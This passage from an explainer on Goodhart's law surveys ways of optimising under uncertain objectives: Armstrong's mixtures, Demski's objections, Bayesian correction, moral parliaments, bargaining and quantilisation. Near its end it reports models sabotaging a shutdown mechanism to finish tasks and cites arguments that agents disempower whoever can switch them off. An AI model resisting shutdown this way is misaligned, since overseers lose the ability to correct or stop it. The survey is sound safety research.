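An agent that maximises the mean of the known variables puts 200 into each and ignores everything else, which is the usual Goodhart failure. When it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables, diminishing returns lead it to spread its resources more widely. It still puts almost nothing into the stiff variables, although people probably care about 4 of them.

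Using the minimum suits the view that value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing ruins the rest. When there are few stiff variables, the agent gambles that none of them matters. With 10, for example, it raises the ordinary variables to 0.91 and the stiff ones to only 0.11. With 40, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level. Armstrong says this "does not feel Goodharty at all".

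Because of this caution, the agent spends about 985 of its 1,000 on the 40 stiff variables, and people probably don't care about 36 of them. If people care about the average, this agent does worse than the one that looked only at the 5 known variables. The second and third rows use the same probabilities, so they differ only because the designers made different assumptions about the form of human values.

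Armstrong also had to supply the list of 1,000 candidates and the fact that more of each is never bad. He acknowledged that producing such a list would be hard. Neth makes a similar point about trying to do well on every proxy in a set, since all of them may miss a feature that nobody can measure.

### Knowing which way the errors go

Uncertainty alone does not change what an agent does. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) writes the true objective as V + W, where V is the proxy and W is an unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors average to zero:

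E[V + W] = V + E[W] = V

The agent then maximises the proxy as if it were certain. To act differently, it needs some information about the direction of the errors.

In Armstrong's example, the owner of a nail factory wants usable nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. The opposite error would give an objective equal to twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. An agent can exclude many such candidates if it knows that fully maximising the proxy would be worse than following some default policy, and the errors then no longer cancel out. A commenter replied that this knowledge counts against only one policy, so the agent could look for another that scores almost as well on the proxy and may be just as harmful.

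Armstrong suggested in 2019 that people's corrections could supply more of this information. If developers respond to a bad plan by penalising it, the agent moves to the nearest unblocked strategy. He proposed that the agent instead treat "avoid X" as evidence about what else people want. Suppose a robot is crossing a room full of objects, and after its developers penalise it for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes vases. If it had learned from examples that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, it would choose a path that crushed fewer unknown objects.

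The robot could even correct for human overconfidence. Suppose people first estimate that they value one object in twelve, then raise this to one in nine and one in six, but later turn out to value one in three. A robot that notices the pattern can adopt one in three before people do. This works when the robot knows what kind of mistake to look for. Armstrong accepted that it would also need a way to represent kinds of uncertainty that nobody has thought of yet, and he was unsure whether that was possible.

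### When ignoring a likely objective is best

Some outcomes that look like Goodhart failures are the best an agent can do. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot in the middle of three squares. One candidate objective gives it a point for every turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, respectively, and can't learn anything more.

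The robot's best plan is to go left and stay there, which earns an expected 0.501 points per turn. If it walked back and forth, it would spend half its time in the middle and earn only 0.25. Staying on the left earns nothing under the other objective, which is almost as likely. But someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the rule before learning the probabilities, because an even chance of a full point is better than a guaranteed quarter of a point.

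Armstrong concludes that people fear such outcomes because they know things about their values that this example leaves out. The right objective may be missing from the list of candidates, or it may have a low probability, for instance because the learning process favours simpler objectives. It may also be hard to satisfy, so the agent puts its effort into easier candidates. Rescaling the candidates to comparable ranges helps with this last problem, but Armstrong considers the first two the hardest to fix.

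The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Suppose it can reach a square worth 0.7 points per turn under the left objective and 0.5 under the right. The expected score there is 0.60, so the robot chooses this compromise. But if another square is worth 1.5 under the left objective and −0.1 under the right, its expected score is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though staying still would have scored higher under the right objective.

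Armstrong also considers a version with diminishing returns, in which the next turn on a square is worth 1/(ln n + 1) after n turns there. As long as both objectives have some probability, the robot never permanently abandons either square. But with probabilities of 99% and 1%, it would stay on the left for about 4 × 10⁴² turns before trying the right. Returns have to diminish much faster to protect an unlikely objective within a realistic time.

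### Demski's objections

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski doubted that averaging several slightly wrong objectives would make them safe to optimise, because the average is also slightly wrong. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but Demski saw no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation. An agent maximising the average also has little incentive to hedge, because it will accept a terrible result under one candidate objective in return for moderate gains under many others.

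Armstrong's approach relies on Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Strong guarantees for this method usually require realisability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but believes that it lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. The agent gives odds of almost 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 70% coin whenever heads are ten ahead of tails, and the same odds in favour of the 30% coin whenever tails are ten ahead. The lead keeps changing over a long series of tosses, so the agent's beliefs never settle.

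An agent learning about human values could have the same trouble, because the right utility function might not be on its list. Demski also questions whether people have a single true utility function. If they don't, it is unclear what a guarantee of finding it would mean.

Demski distinguishes realisability from calibration. A learner is calibrated if its predictions match results on average. If plans with a predicted score above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner marks such predictions down and may choose a plan rated 0.989 instead. A Bayesian agent with a poor prior may repeat this overestimate even after seeing many examples. Calibration helps with ordinary overestimates, but a learner can only correct errors it has had a chance to observe, and it may have no experience of the extreme plans that a powerful search would find.

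### The one-half argument

Even if the true objective is on the list, the agent may sacrifice it completely. Suppose every candidate gives scores between 0 and 1, the true objective has a weight of 0.4, and one wrong objective has the remaining 0.6.

| Plan | Score on the true objective | Score on the wrong objective | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

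The agent chooses plan B, which is worthless to the people it serves. A weight of 0.4 on the true objective only sets how much the agent will give up on one objective to gain on the other, so it does not reserve 40% of the resources for the true objective.

In this example, plan A wins once the true objective's weight rises above about 0.41. If plan A scored 0 on the wrong objective, the weight would have to exceed one half. To find what a larger weight guarantees, call it w and suppose that some plan scores 1 on the true objective. That plan's average is at least w. Any plan that scores u on the true objective has an average of at most wu + (1 − w). A plan can therefore be the agent's choice only if wu + (1 − w) ≥ w, which means:

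u ≥ 2 − 1/w

The formula guarantees a true score of at least 0.33 for a weight of 0.6 and at least 0.89 for a weight of 0.9, but it gives no guarantee for weights of 0.5 or less.

Demski expects typical cases to be better than this worst case. Candidate objectives that fit the same evidence about people should agree on many plans, so it should be hard to satisfy some while completely failing others. But they agree mainly on familiar plans. A powerful agent also searches unfamiliar ones, where the candidates differ more and some may give unusually high scores. Even if one candidate correctly rates such a plan as terrible, high scores from the others can outweigh that rating in the average.

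A commenter thought that the agent would ask its overseer whenever plausible candidate objectives disagreed. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but only until distinguishing the remaining candidates took more effort than it was worth. The agent would then optimise their mixture as hard as it could.

### Armstrong's replies

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability, meaning that the right utility function must be among the candidates. He planned to ensure this by defining the right function as the result of a specified process that turns evidence about people into preferences, so that a large enough set of candidates would include it by definition. He added that the process need not foresee every future problem, as long as the resulting values made it possible to recognise a problem when it arose.

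This definition moves the difficulty into the process. Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that a powerful optimiser will find places where a formal definition of human values gives a higher score than people's real values would. Learning more brings the agent closer to the formal definition, but it can't correct an error in that definition. Demski suspected that a process designed without assuming realisability would be more robust, partly because people may not exactly have a utility function.

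Armstrong also replied to the one-half argument, saying that the true objective could fall to its minimum only if its value was roughly proportional to resources. If people lose a great deal when some key variable gets too low, the agent has a strong reason to keep it up. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.4 and receives a share s of the resources, while the wrong objective has a weight of 0.6 and scores 1 − s. The table shows what the agent does under three possible forms of the true objective.

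| Score of the true objective | Share of resources it receives | Its final score |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0% | 0 |
| √s | 11% | 0.33 |
| s^(1/10) | 5% | 0.74 |

In the last row, the true objective has very steep losses near zero, so a small share of the resources preserves most of its value. This protection requires that the agent can divide the resources. If plans A and B are the only options, with the scores given earlier, the agent still chooses B.

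Demski preferred not to rely on assumptions about resources and hoped to find a guarantee based on the overlap between candidates. He also mentioned an alternative, which is to raise each score to the power of its candidate's weight and multiply the results. Plan A then scores 1^0.4 × 0.3^0.6, or about 0.49, and plan B scores 0. Maximising this product gives the same choice as maximising the weighted average of the scores' logarithms. This makes losses steep near zero for every candidate, much as Armstrong assumes they are for the true objective. The drawback is that a plan scores 0 overall if it scores 0 on any candidate, however unlikely that candidate is.

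Armstrong's later *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) describes which mistakes a mixture of objectives can tolerate. He divides variables into those people can trade against each other, those that are necessary for anything else to matter, and those that become disastrous if they fall too low. Being somewhat wrong about how many variables matter in each group usually does limited harm, but leaving out a key variable, or treating a necessary one as tradeable, makes the mixture vulnerable to Goodhart's law again.

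Even with the right groups, the agent will gamble. Suppose 1,000 variables might be necessary and 100 really are. Sacrificing one of the 1,000 carries a 10% chance of losing everything, so the agent does it if the gain elsewhere is more than about 11%. If ten such trades are available and each multiplies the remaining value by 1.12, the agent makes them all. The expected gain is about 8%, and the chance of losing everything is about 65%.

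Armstrong would answer that designers who find this gamble unacceptable should include that judgement in the objective. If they have a good reason to prefer a more cautious rule, such as maximising the worst score, they can use that reason to improve the mixture. This makes the method flexible, but its safety then depends on the designers expressing all their reasons correctly.

### When Bayesian estimates remove the bias

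The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Decision analysts call this bias the optimiser's curse. It underlies regressional Goodhart, and Bayesian reasoning can fully correct it. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth 10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation, or typical error, of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time.

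A Bayesian agent adjusts its estimate of each action's value towards the value it expected in advance, and adjusts unreliable estimates more. If its prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 20, it lowers a precise estimate of 12 to 11.9 and a noisy estimate of 130 to 5. It then chooses the action with the precise estimate.

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, examined how much this correction can achieve. Their *AISC team report* treats each action's proxy score as its true value plus an error that is zero on average. The agent calculates each action's expected true value given the scores and picks the action with the highest estimate. If its beliefs about the values and errors are correct, the estimate for the chosen action is no longer biased. The action may still turn out badly, but the agent could not have chosen better with the information it had.

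The shape of the error distribution determines whether a high score is good evidence of a high value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains why light-tailed errors often do little damage. In a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Very large errors are so unlikely that a very high score usually comes from a fairly large error combined with a fairly high true value.

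The AI Safety Camp team found a worse pattern when some actions had much noisier scores than others. In a simplified version of their example, true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half the actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 10, but the agent can't tell which are which. An action that scores 2 has an expected true value of about 1.2, while one that scores 5 has an expected true value of only 0.05, because its score almost certainly comes from a large error. A Bayesian agent would therefore choose the action that scores 2. When the team constructed errors that clustered around several values, the expected true value rose and fell more than once as the proxy score increased.

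These results require the agent to have the right beliefs about the errors. The AI Safety Camp team agreed with Demski that no real agent could specify or calculate those beliefs exactly. A real agent's estimated beliefs are then a proxy for the ideal ones, so maximising under them allows a second-level version of Goodhart's law. Adding beliefs about how wrong those estimates are creates the same problem one level higher, and the team doubted that adding them would help. The team's examples also assume that an action's error is independent of its true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without that assumption.

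### Which kinds of Goodhart's law averaging can address

The case for averaging is strongest for regressional Goodhart. Demski was willing to agree with Armstrong about this form, as long as "accounting for all our uncertainty" included calibration.

Extremal Goodhart is harder because it arises in conditions the agent has never seen. When a commenter raised this about the 2018 model, Armstrong replied that an agent would act more conservatively if it expected such a change and included it in its utility function. Demski's doubts about realisability and calibration apply most strongly here, since the agent has to know about the change before experiencing it. Demski suspected that better knowledge of the objective justifies more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount. Marklund and colleagues later proved that even a proxy containing little information about people's preferences can improve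 on present performance if the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough.

Demski left causal Goodhart aside, but David Manheim defended averaging for that case in the comments. Suppose designers mistakenly believe that people want only endorphins, chemicals the brain releases during pleasure. A powerful AI pursuing that goal might fill the universe with drugged rats. If half the weight goes to another measure of satisfaction, plans that make people truly satisfied may score highest, because they also produce some endorphins. Demski replied that an agent with equal weights on paperclips and staples has no general reason to make both. It would make whichever is more efficient to produce, unless it found an object that serves well enough as either. Manheim thought uncertainty about causes was different, because acting on the real cause of satisfaction should improve most measures that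 depend on it.

Armstrong said his 2018 model had no real answer to adversarial Goodhart, where others exploit the proxy. Demski thought a solution would probably need random choice, as in quantilisation, which picks at random from a set of good options. A reader of Armstrong's 2021 post gave the example of a driver crossing land that an enemy has mined. If there are two roads and one mine, an enemy who can predict the driver's choice will always mine that road. If the driver tosses a coin, the chance of meeting the mine is one half wherever the enemy puts it. Averaging over the possible positions of the mine does not by itself give the driver a reason to toss the coin.

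### The cost of permanent uncertainty

Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, asked Armstrong what would happen if the agent's uncertainty never went away. The agent might use enormous resources on things that people could have valued but don't. People could avoid this waste by shutting the agent down in time, but then most of the safety would come from the ability to shut it down.

Armstrong responded in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* (2019) by separating uncertainty, which more knowledge can remove, from what he called fuzziness, which it can't. Suppose an AI's designers simulate 100 conversations that introduce someone to population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. The person decides that total wellbeing matters in 45 of them, chooses average wellbeing in 15, and settles on some compromise in 40. The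 designers then have nothing more to learn about the person's possible opinions. They can adopt the most common view, weight the views by how often they occurred, give them equal weights, or use a rule that protects whichever view is doing worst. If they choose a mixture, they are deciding how to treat conflicting values, and further evidence won't remove the mixture.

The loss that worried Dai remains either way. Armstrong was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the probable failure of maximising one wrong objective, especially as he believed human values have diminishing returns. His 2018 model gives an idea of how large the loss could be. With 40 stiff variables, the agent that maximises the expected mean uses about 590 of its 1,000 units on variables nobody cares about. If it knew which 105 variables mattered, it could raise their average from 1.15 to about 3.0.

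Yudkowsky points out two further problems. If no evidence can change the agent's beliefs about its objective, it learns nothing from a person shouting "Stop!" And if its uncertainty is broad enough to cover every possible mistake, it may be too cautious to do anything useful. Its developers might then turn off the caution in situations that seem safe, and the agent would optimise at full strength even in those they had misjudged.

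## What if the possible objectives are never averaged into one?

An agent can keep its candidate objectives separate and choose between plans by some rule other than their average. The main attraction is avoiding the common scale that averaging needs. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who could give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner gives 40% probability to an impartial moral theory, which scores the charity at 1,000 and the relatives at 10, and 60% to a theory that puts family first, which scores the charity at 40 and the relatives at 60. The charity has the higher average, 424 against 40. But the units are arbitrary. Multiplying the second theory's scores by 50 doesn't change what that theory recommends, yet it gives the relatives the higher average, 1,804 against 1,600.

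An unlikely theory can also determine the choice if its numbers are large enough, which Makins calls swamping. If the winner gives 0.1% probability to a theory on which helping relatives is a million points better, that theory adds 1,000 points to the average for helping them and outweighs everything else. Makins proposes scoring each option by how much the person would want it if the theory were true, which puts all the scores on the scale of one person's desires. An AI's designers would have to specify how strong those desires are.

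Designers could instead rescale each candidate objective's scores to the same range, but then irrelevant options can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a grant-maker undecided between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 under both theories, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0, and eradicating a disease scores 15 and 9. With equal weights and scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, disease eradication wins with 0.70 against 0.50 for each of the others. If someone then proposes a cruel experiment on rats that scores −50 and 0, nobody would fund it, but it widens the first theory's range so much that cash transfers win, by 0.93 to 0.91. Designers can prevent this by measuring the range only across options that no other option beats under every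 theory.

The table compares averaging with seven other rules. The last column asks whether multiplying one candidate's scores by a constant can change the choice.

| Rule | Can it paralyse the agent? | Can one unlikely candidate decide? | Do scales matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Act only if no candidate objects | Yes, often | It can block a plan | No |
| Pick the plan most likely to be best | Only if it requires a clear lead | No | No |
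| Strict priority | Yes, if every plan risks breaking the top goal | Yes, if it ranks first | No |
| Best worst case | Yes, if doing nothing is safest | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament | No | No | No |
| Bargaining | No | Yes, from some starting points | No |
| Quantilisation | No | Yes, but with a cap on expected harm | Yes, if it ranks plans by an average |

### Goals that cannot share one ranking

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a utility function. His argument starts from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that some very plausible principles contradict each other. One of these proofs, by Gustaf Arrhenius, compares four populations. The numbers here are illustrative.

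| Population | Members | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people with welfare 100 | Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely good, so A is at least as good as D |
| B | The same 100 people at 101, plus a million at 1 | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A |
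| C | 1,000,100 people at 2 | Equality can justify a loss for a few if enough others gain, so C is at least as good as B |
| D | 1,000,100 people at 3 | Everyone in D is better off than everyone in C, so D is better than C |

Applied in turn, the four principles imply that A is better than itself. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it has to violate at least one of the principles. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because a network that gives each outcome one score also ranks every pair. Finding a better way to weigh goals against each other doesn't help either. A formula that balances total against average wellbeing for today's population might give the average no weight at all once technology allowed a much larger population.

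Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the principles. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system that allocates medical care or controls weapons while people still disagree about it. He conceded that the stakes are lower for present systems but argued that the same tensions already arise in small decisions.

### What the uncertainty theorems bound

Eckersley's first substitute for a utility function is a partial order, which can rank two outcomes, treat them as equal or leave them unranked. He proved that avoiding a circle of this kind requires leaving at least two of its principles undecided. If the system left only the comparison between A and D undecided, the other three principles would still imply that D is better than A. It must therefore leave another comparison undecided too, such as the one between A and B.

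His other substitute is a probability distribution over complete rankings. The theorem implies that the probabilities of violating each principle can't all be below 1/(n + 1) in a circle of n + 1 steps. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities must add up to at least 1. With four steps, the system must therefore give at least one principle a 25% or greater chance of being wrong. The bound weakens as the circle gets longer, falling to 1% at 100 steps.

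Both theorems limit how decided a consistent system can be, not how much harm it might do. Eckersley thought the biggest problem with partial orders was how an agent should act when it can't rank its options. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research, but he found none of these ideal.

Probabilities allow more flexible rules. An agent could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act on a 70–30 split and ask about a 55–45 split. This rule needs no common scale for comparing the objectives, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake, so the agent would act on a 70% chance of a trivial improvement despite a 30% chance of a disaster.

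Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that contain no uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others. He suggested that agents with uncertain objectives will disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither claim. Even if the second is true, such agents could still disempower many others, since anyone able to switch an agent off threatens nearly everything it might want.

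### Incomplete preferences as a design

A more recent argument for leaving options unranked concerns how AI systems learn from people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that developers usually train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick one. Suppose a person scores answer X at 10 for usefulness and 2 for tact, and answer Y at 4 for usefulness and 7 for tact. If they have to choose, they pick X whenever they give usefulness more than about 45% of the weight. That weight may vary from day to day, which can change their choice.

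Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who is forced to choose between options they can't compare looks erratic to an AI assistant. If the assistant is also certain about what the person values, it never sees letting the person decide as the best option. They propose letting people report that two options can't be compared and having the assistant learn several utilities instead of one. The assistant then prefers one plan to another only if it is better on at least one utility and worse on none.

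Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equally good. If X and Y were equally good, raising both of X's scores by 0.1 would make X better than Y. Here the improved X would still be less tactful than Y, so the person could still be unable to choose. An agent that makes a series of trades between unranked options can end up with something it ranks below what it started with, unless another rule prevents this.

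The main drawback is paralysis. If candidate objectives ranked plans independently, two of them would agree on which of two plans is better half the time, but ten would agree only once in 512. Realistic candidates agree more often than that, but adding one never increases the number of plans that beat the alternatives. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their assistant takes no action when its options are incomparable, and expect it to defer to people more often.

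### Goals with no exchange rate

"Non-Archimedean", the last term in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper, describes utilities that lack a property of ordinary numbers. If you add any positive number to itself enough times, the total eventually exceeds any other number. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one. The standard example is a set of goals ranked in strict order of priority.

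Benavoli and colleagues use them to make an assistant obey shutdown instructions. Suppose the assistant gets a bonus of 25 for obeying, but could gain 10 for each task it finishes by staying on. The bonus outweighs two remaining tasks but not three. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but then every obedient plan would score infinity, and the assistant couldn't tell good work from bad. Giving each plan separate scores for obedience and tasks solves both problems. The assistant compares obedience first, and tasks only if obedience is equal.

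Their title says that safety requires such utilities, but the argument assumes no limit on what the tasks could be worth. When the designers know a limit, a large enough finite bonus works, as in Nayebi's weighted ranking of safety goals.

Strict priority also works badly for goals that no action can guarantee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an assistant whose top rule was "do not kill" might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is a better top priority because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

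*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the special ranking is needed. It distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after being asked to shut down. The request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences might have enough reason to obey. This argument offers no protection against an agent that has learned the wrong values or does not care what people want.

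### Judging plans by their worst score

A worst-case rule judges each plan by its lowest score under any candidate objective. Suppose one plan scores 100, 100 and 4 under three candidate objectives, and another scores 5 under all three. The agent chooses the second plan, giving up 95 points under two objectives to gain 1 under the third.

This rule depends even more on scales than averaging does. If the third candidate's scores were all 10 points higher, the two plans' lowest scores would be 14 and 5, and the agent would choose the other plan. Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores never changes which plan has the highest average. A candidate whose scores are always the lowest can also determine the agent's choice, even if that candidate is almost certainly wrong.

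In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argued that the rule discards knowledge about trade-offs. If one thing people need has already fallen below its safe level, it alone determines the worst score, so the agent would sacrifice everything else of value for the tiniest chance of restoring it. Even if only a few of a trillion trillion variables matter, the rule treats a loss in any of them as unacceptable.

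This is why he preferred to include any good reason for caution in a mixture. Designers can estimate how much they would give up to avoid a feared disaster, and the mixture can then balance that protection against other gains.

Armstrong did not fully prove that a mixture always does at least as well as a minimum. He allowed that people might be too clever in trying to account for all their preferences, and that a crude minimum could then be safer in practice. If the agent may choose between plans by lottery, the choice with the best worst case always maximises some weighted average of the candidate objectives. But the weights depend on the available plans and need not reflect how likely each candidate is to be right.

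### A parliament of objectives

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is correct) have looked for rules that produce compromises. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

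Their main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right.

| Dish | Only humans matter (40%) | Vertebrates matter (30%) | All animals matter (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

If Kira follows the most probable view, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be allowed, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being allowed. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to choose the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. The views that forbid it do so only because another dish would be slightly more pleasant or better for Kira.

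The delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This encourages such bargains by giving even a large majority a reason to negotiate with a minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so a very unpopular option doesn't win by luck. Delegates never compare scores across theories, and a theory can't gain influence by claiming that everything is at stake.

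Newberry and Ord also argue that averaging tends to miss compromises. Suppose two candidates score plan A at 10 and 1, plan B at 1 and 10, and plan C at 6 each. Averaging selects C only if the first candidate's weight is between 44% and 56%. With equal numbers of delegates, a parliament would settle on C, since each side expects only 5.5 from the lottery. But if the first candidate has 70% of the delegates, they can expect 7.3 from the lottery and have no reason to accept C outright. They might accept a deal with a one-in-three chance of A and otherwise C, which gives both sides more than the lottery.

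The drawback is that the parliament's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose three equally likely theories rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's choice depends on which pair it considers. Newberry and Ord regard this as almost unavoidable, citing Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

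The parliament also has no settled rules for how its delegates should negotiate. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) had to choose specific voting rules for agents that learn from reward. Under one rule, tactical voting sometimes made the agent ignore how much was at stake or miss a compromise. An alternative scales each theory's scores by how much they vary, but irrelevant options can then change the result.

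### Bargaining without a common scale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise by replacing the parliament with a standard formula from bargaining theory. If candidate i has probability pᵢ and gives a plan the score uᵢ, the agent maximises the product

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where dᵢ is the score candidate i gives to the "disagreement point", which stands for what happens if the bargaining fails. Multiplying all of one candidate's scores by 1,000, including its dᵢ, multiplies every plan's product by the same number, so the choice doesn't change.

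Suppose an agent divides a budget between two causes, and each candidate's score equals the share its cause receives. If the candidates' probabilities are 70% and 30% and each dᵢ is zero, the agent splits the budget 70–30. An agent that averaged the scores would give the whole budget to the more probable candidate's cause. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like this proportional rule.

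Because the formula uses expected scores, it doesn't exclude extreme outcomes on its own. A 70% chance of giving the whole budget to the first cause and a 30% chance of giving it all to the second has the same expected scores as the 70–30 split, so the agent is indifferent between the two.

The result also depends on the disagreement point, and nobody knows how to choose one for objectives that don't really bargain. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. For the 1% candidate, disagreement is as bad as the worst available split, but for the 99% candidate it is 100 points worse than the worst available split. The agent then gives the whole budget to the 1% candidate, because moving from no budget to all of it raises the 99% candidate's gain over disagreement only from 100 to 101.

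Another problem appears when the agent faces several choices. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal probability to a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, under which the choice about killing matters most.

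| Combined choice | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst result for each theory as the disagreement point, she tosses a coin for both and gets an expected score of 0 under each theory. If she bargains over both together, she chooses the second row, worth 9 under each. Parliaments have the same problem, and combining every choice of a lifetime into one decision would be hopelessly complicated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging on a suitable common scale is better, though they think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists extreme candidates.

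### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

Quantilisation limits how hard an agent optimises instead of changing how it combines objectives. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designers start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what a person might do. The agent ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

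A quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Expected harm of any kind, even one nobody has listed, can therefore rise at most tenfold. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary plans is a disaster that the agent's objective wrongly scores highest. A maximiser always picks such a plan, while the quantiliser picks one 1 time in 100, ten times the ordinary rate. For any q, expected harm is at most 1/q times its ordinary level, and no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

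The same limit applies to good actions. If ordinary behaviour produces a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 produces it at most once in 100 million. Reducing q makes the agent more capable and weakens the guarantee in proportion.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee much faster. Two choices with q = 0.1 can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely. Suppose an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and ordinary traders do each half the time. With q = 0.5, no single choice is more than twice as likely as usual, but the agent could spell out a computer program over a million choices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the costs are independent, which rules out harm that depends on a pattern across choices.

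The guarantee also depends on what the objective leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true reward into a part the agent can see and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only be harmful, quantilisation has the best guaranteed performance. But if it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of people has a guarantee. For example, suppose the hidden reward is 1 for 90% of ordinary actions and −9 for the other 10%, so the average is zero. If the agent's objective happens to favour the harmful 10%, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses only from those and gets a hidden reward of −9.

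Carey tested the method in three simple games, each with a flawed reward and a set of human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel far without falling. Agents trained to maximise the flawed rewards exploited them in all three games, and the quantilisers did better than these agents on the true reward. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee did not strictly apply to the agents, because they had only a limited sample of human play and could copy the best part of it only approximately.

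## Does uncertainty about its goal keep an agent open to correction?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction if the person correcting it knows something about the goal that the agent can't easily learn in another way. This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the agent's idea of what the goal might be is wrong.

An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist correction. A robot built only to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Language models can behave similarly. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment that gave models a series of tasks and warned them that asking for the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4 and GPT-5,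 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks.

### Assistance games

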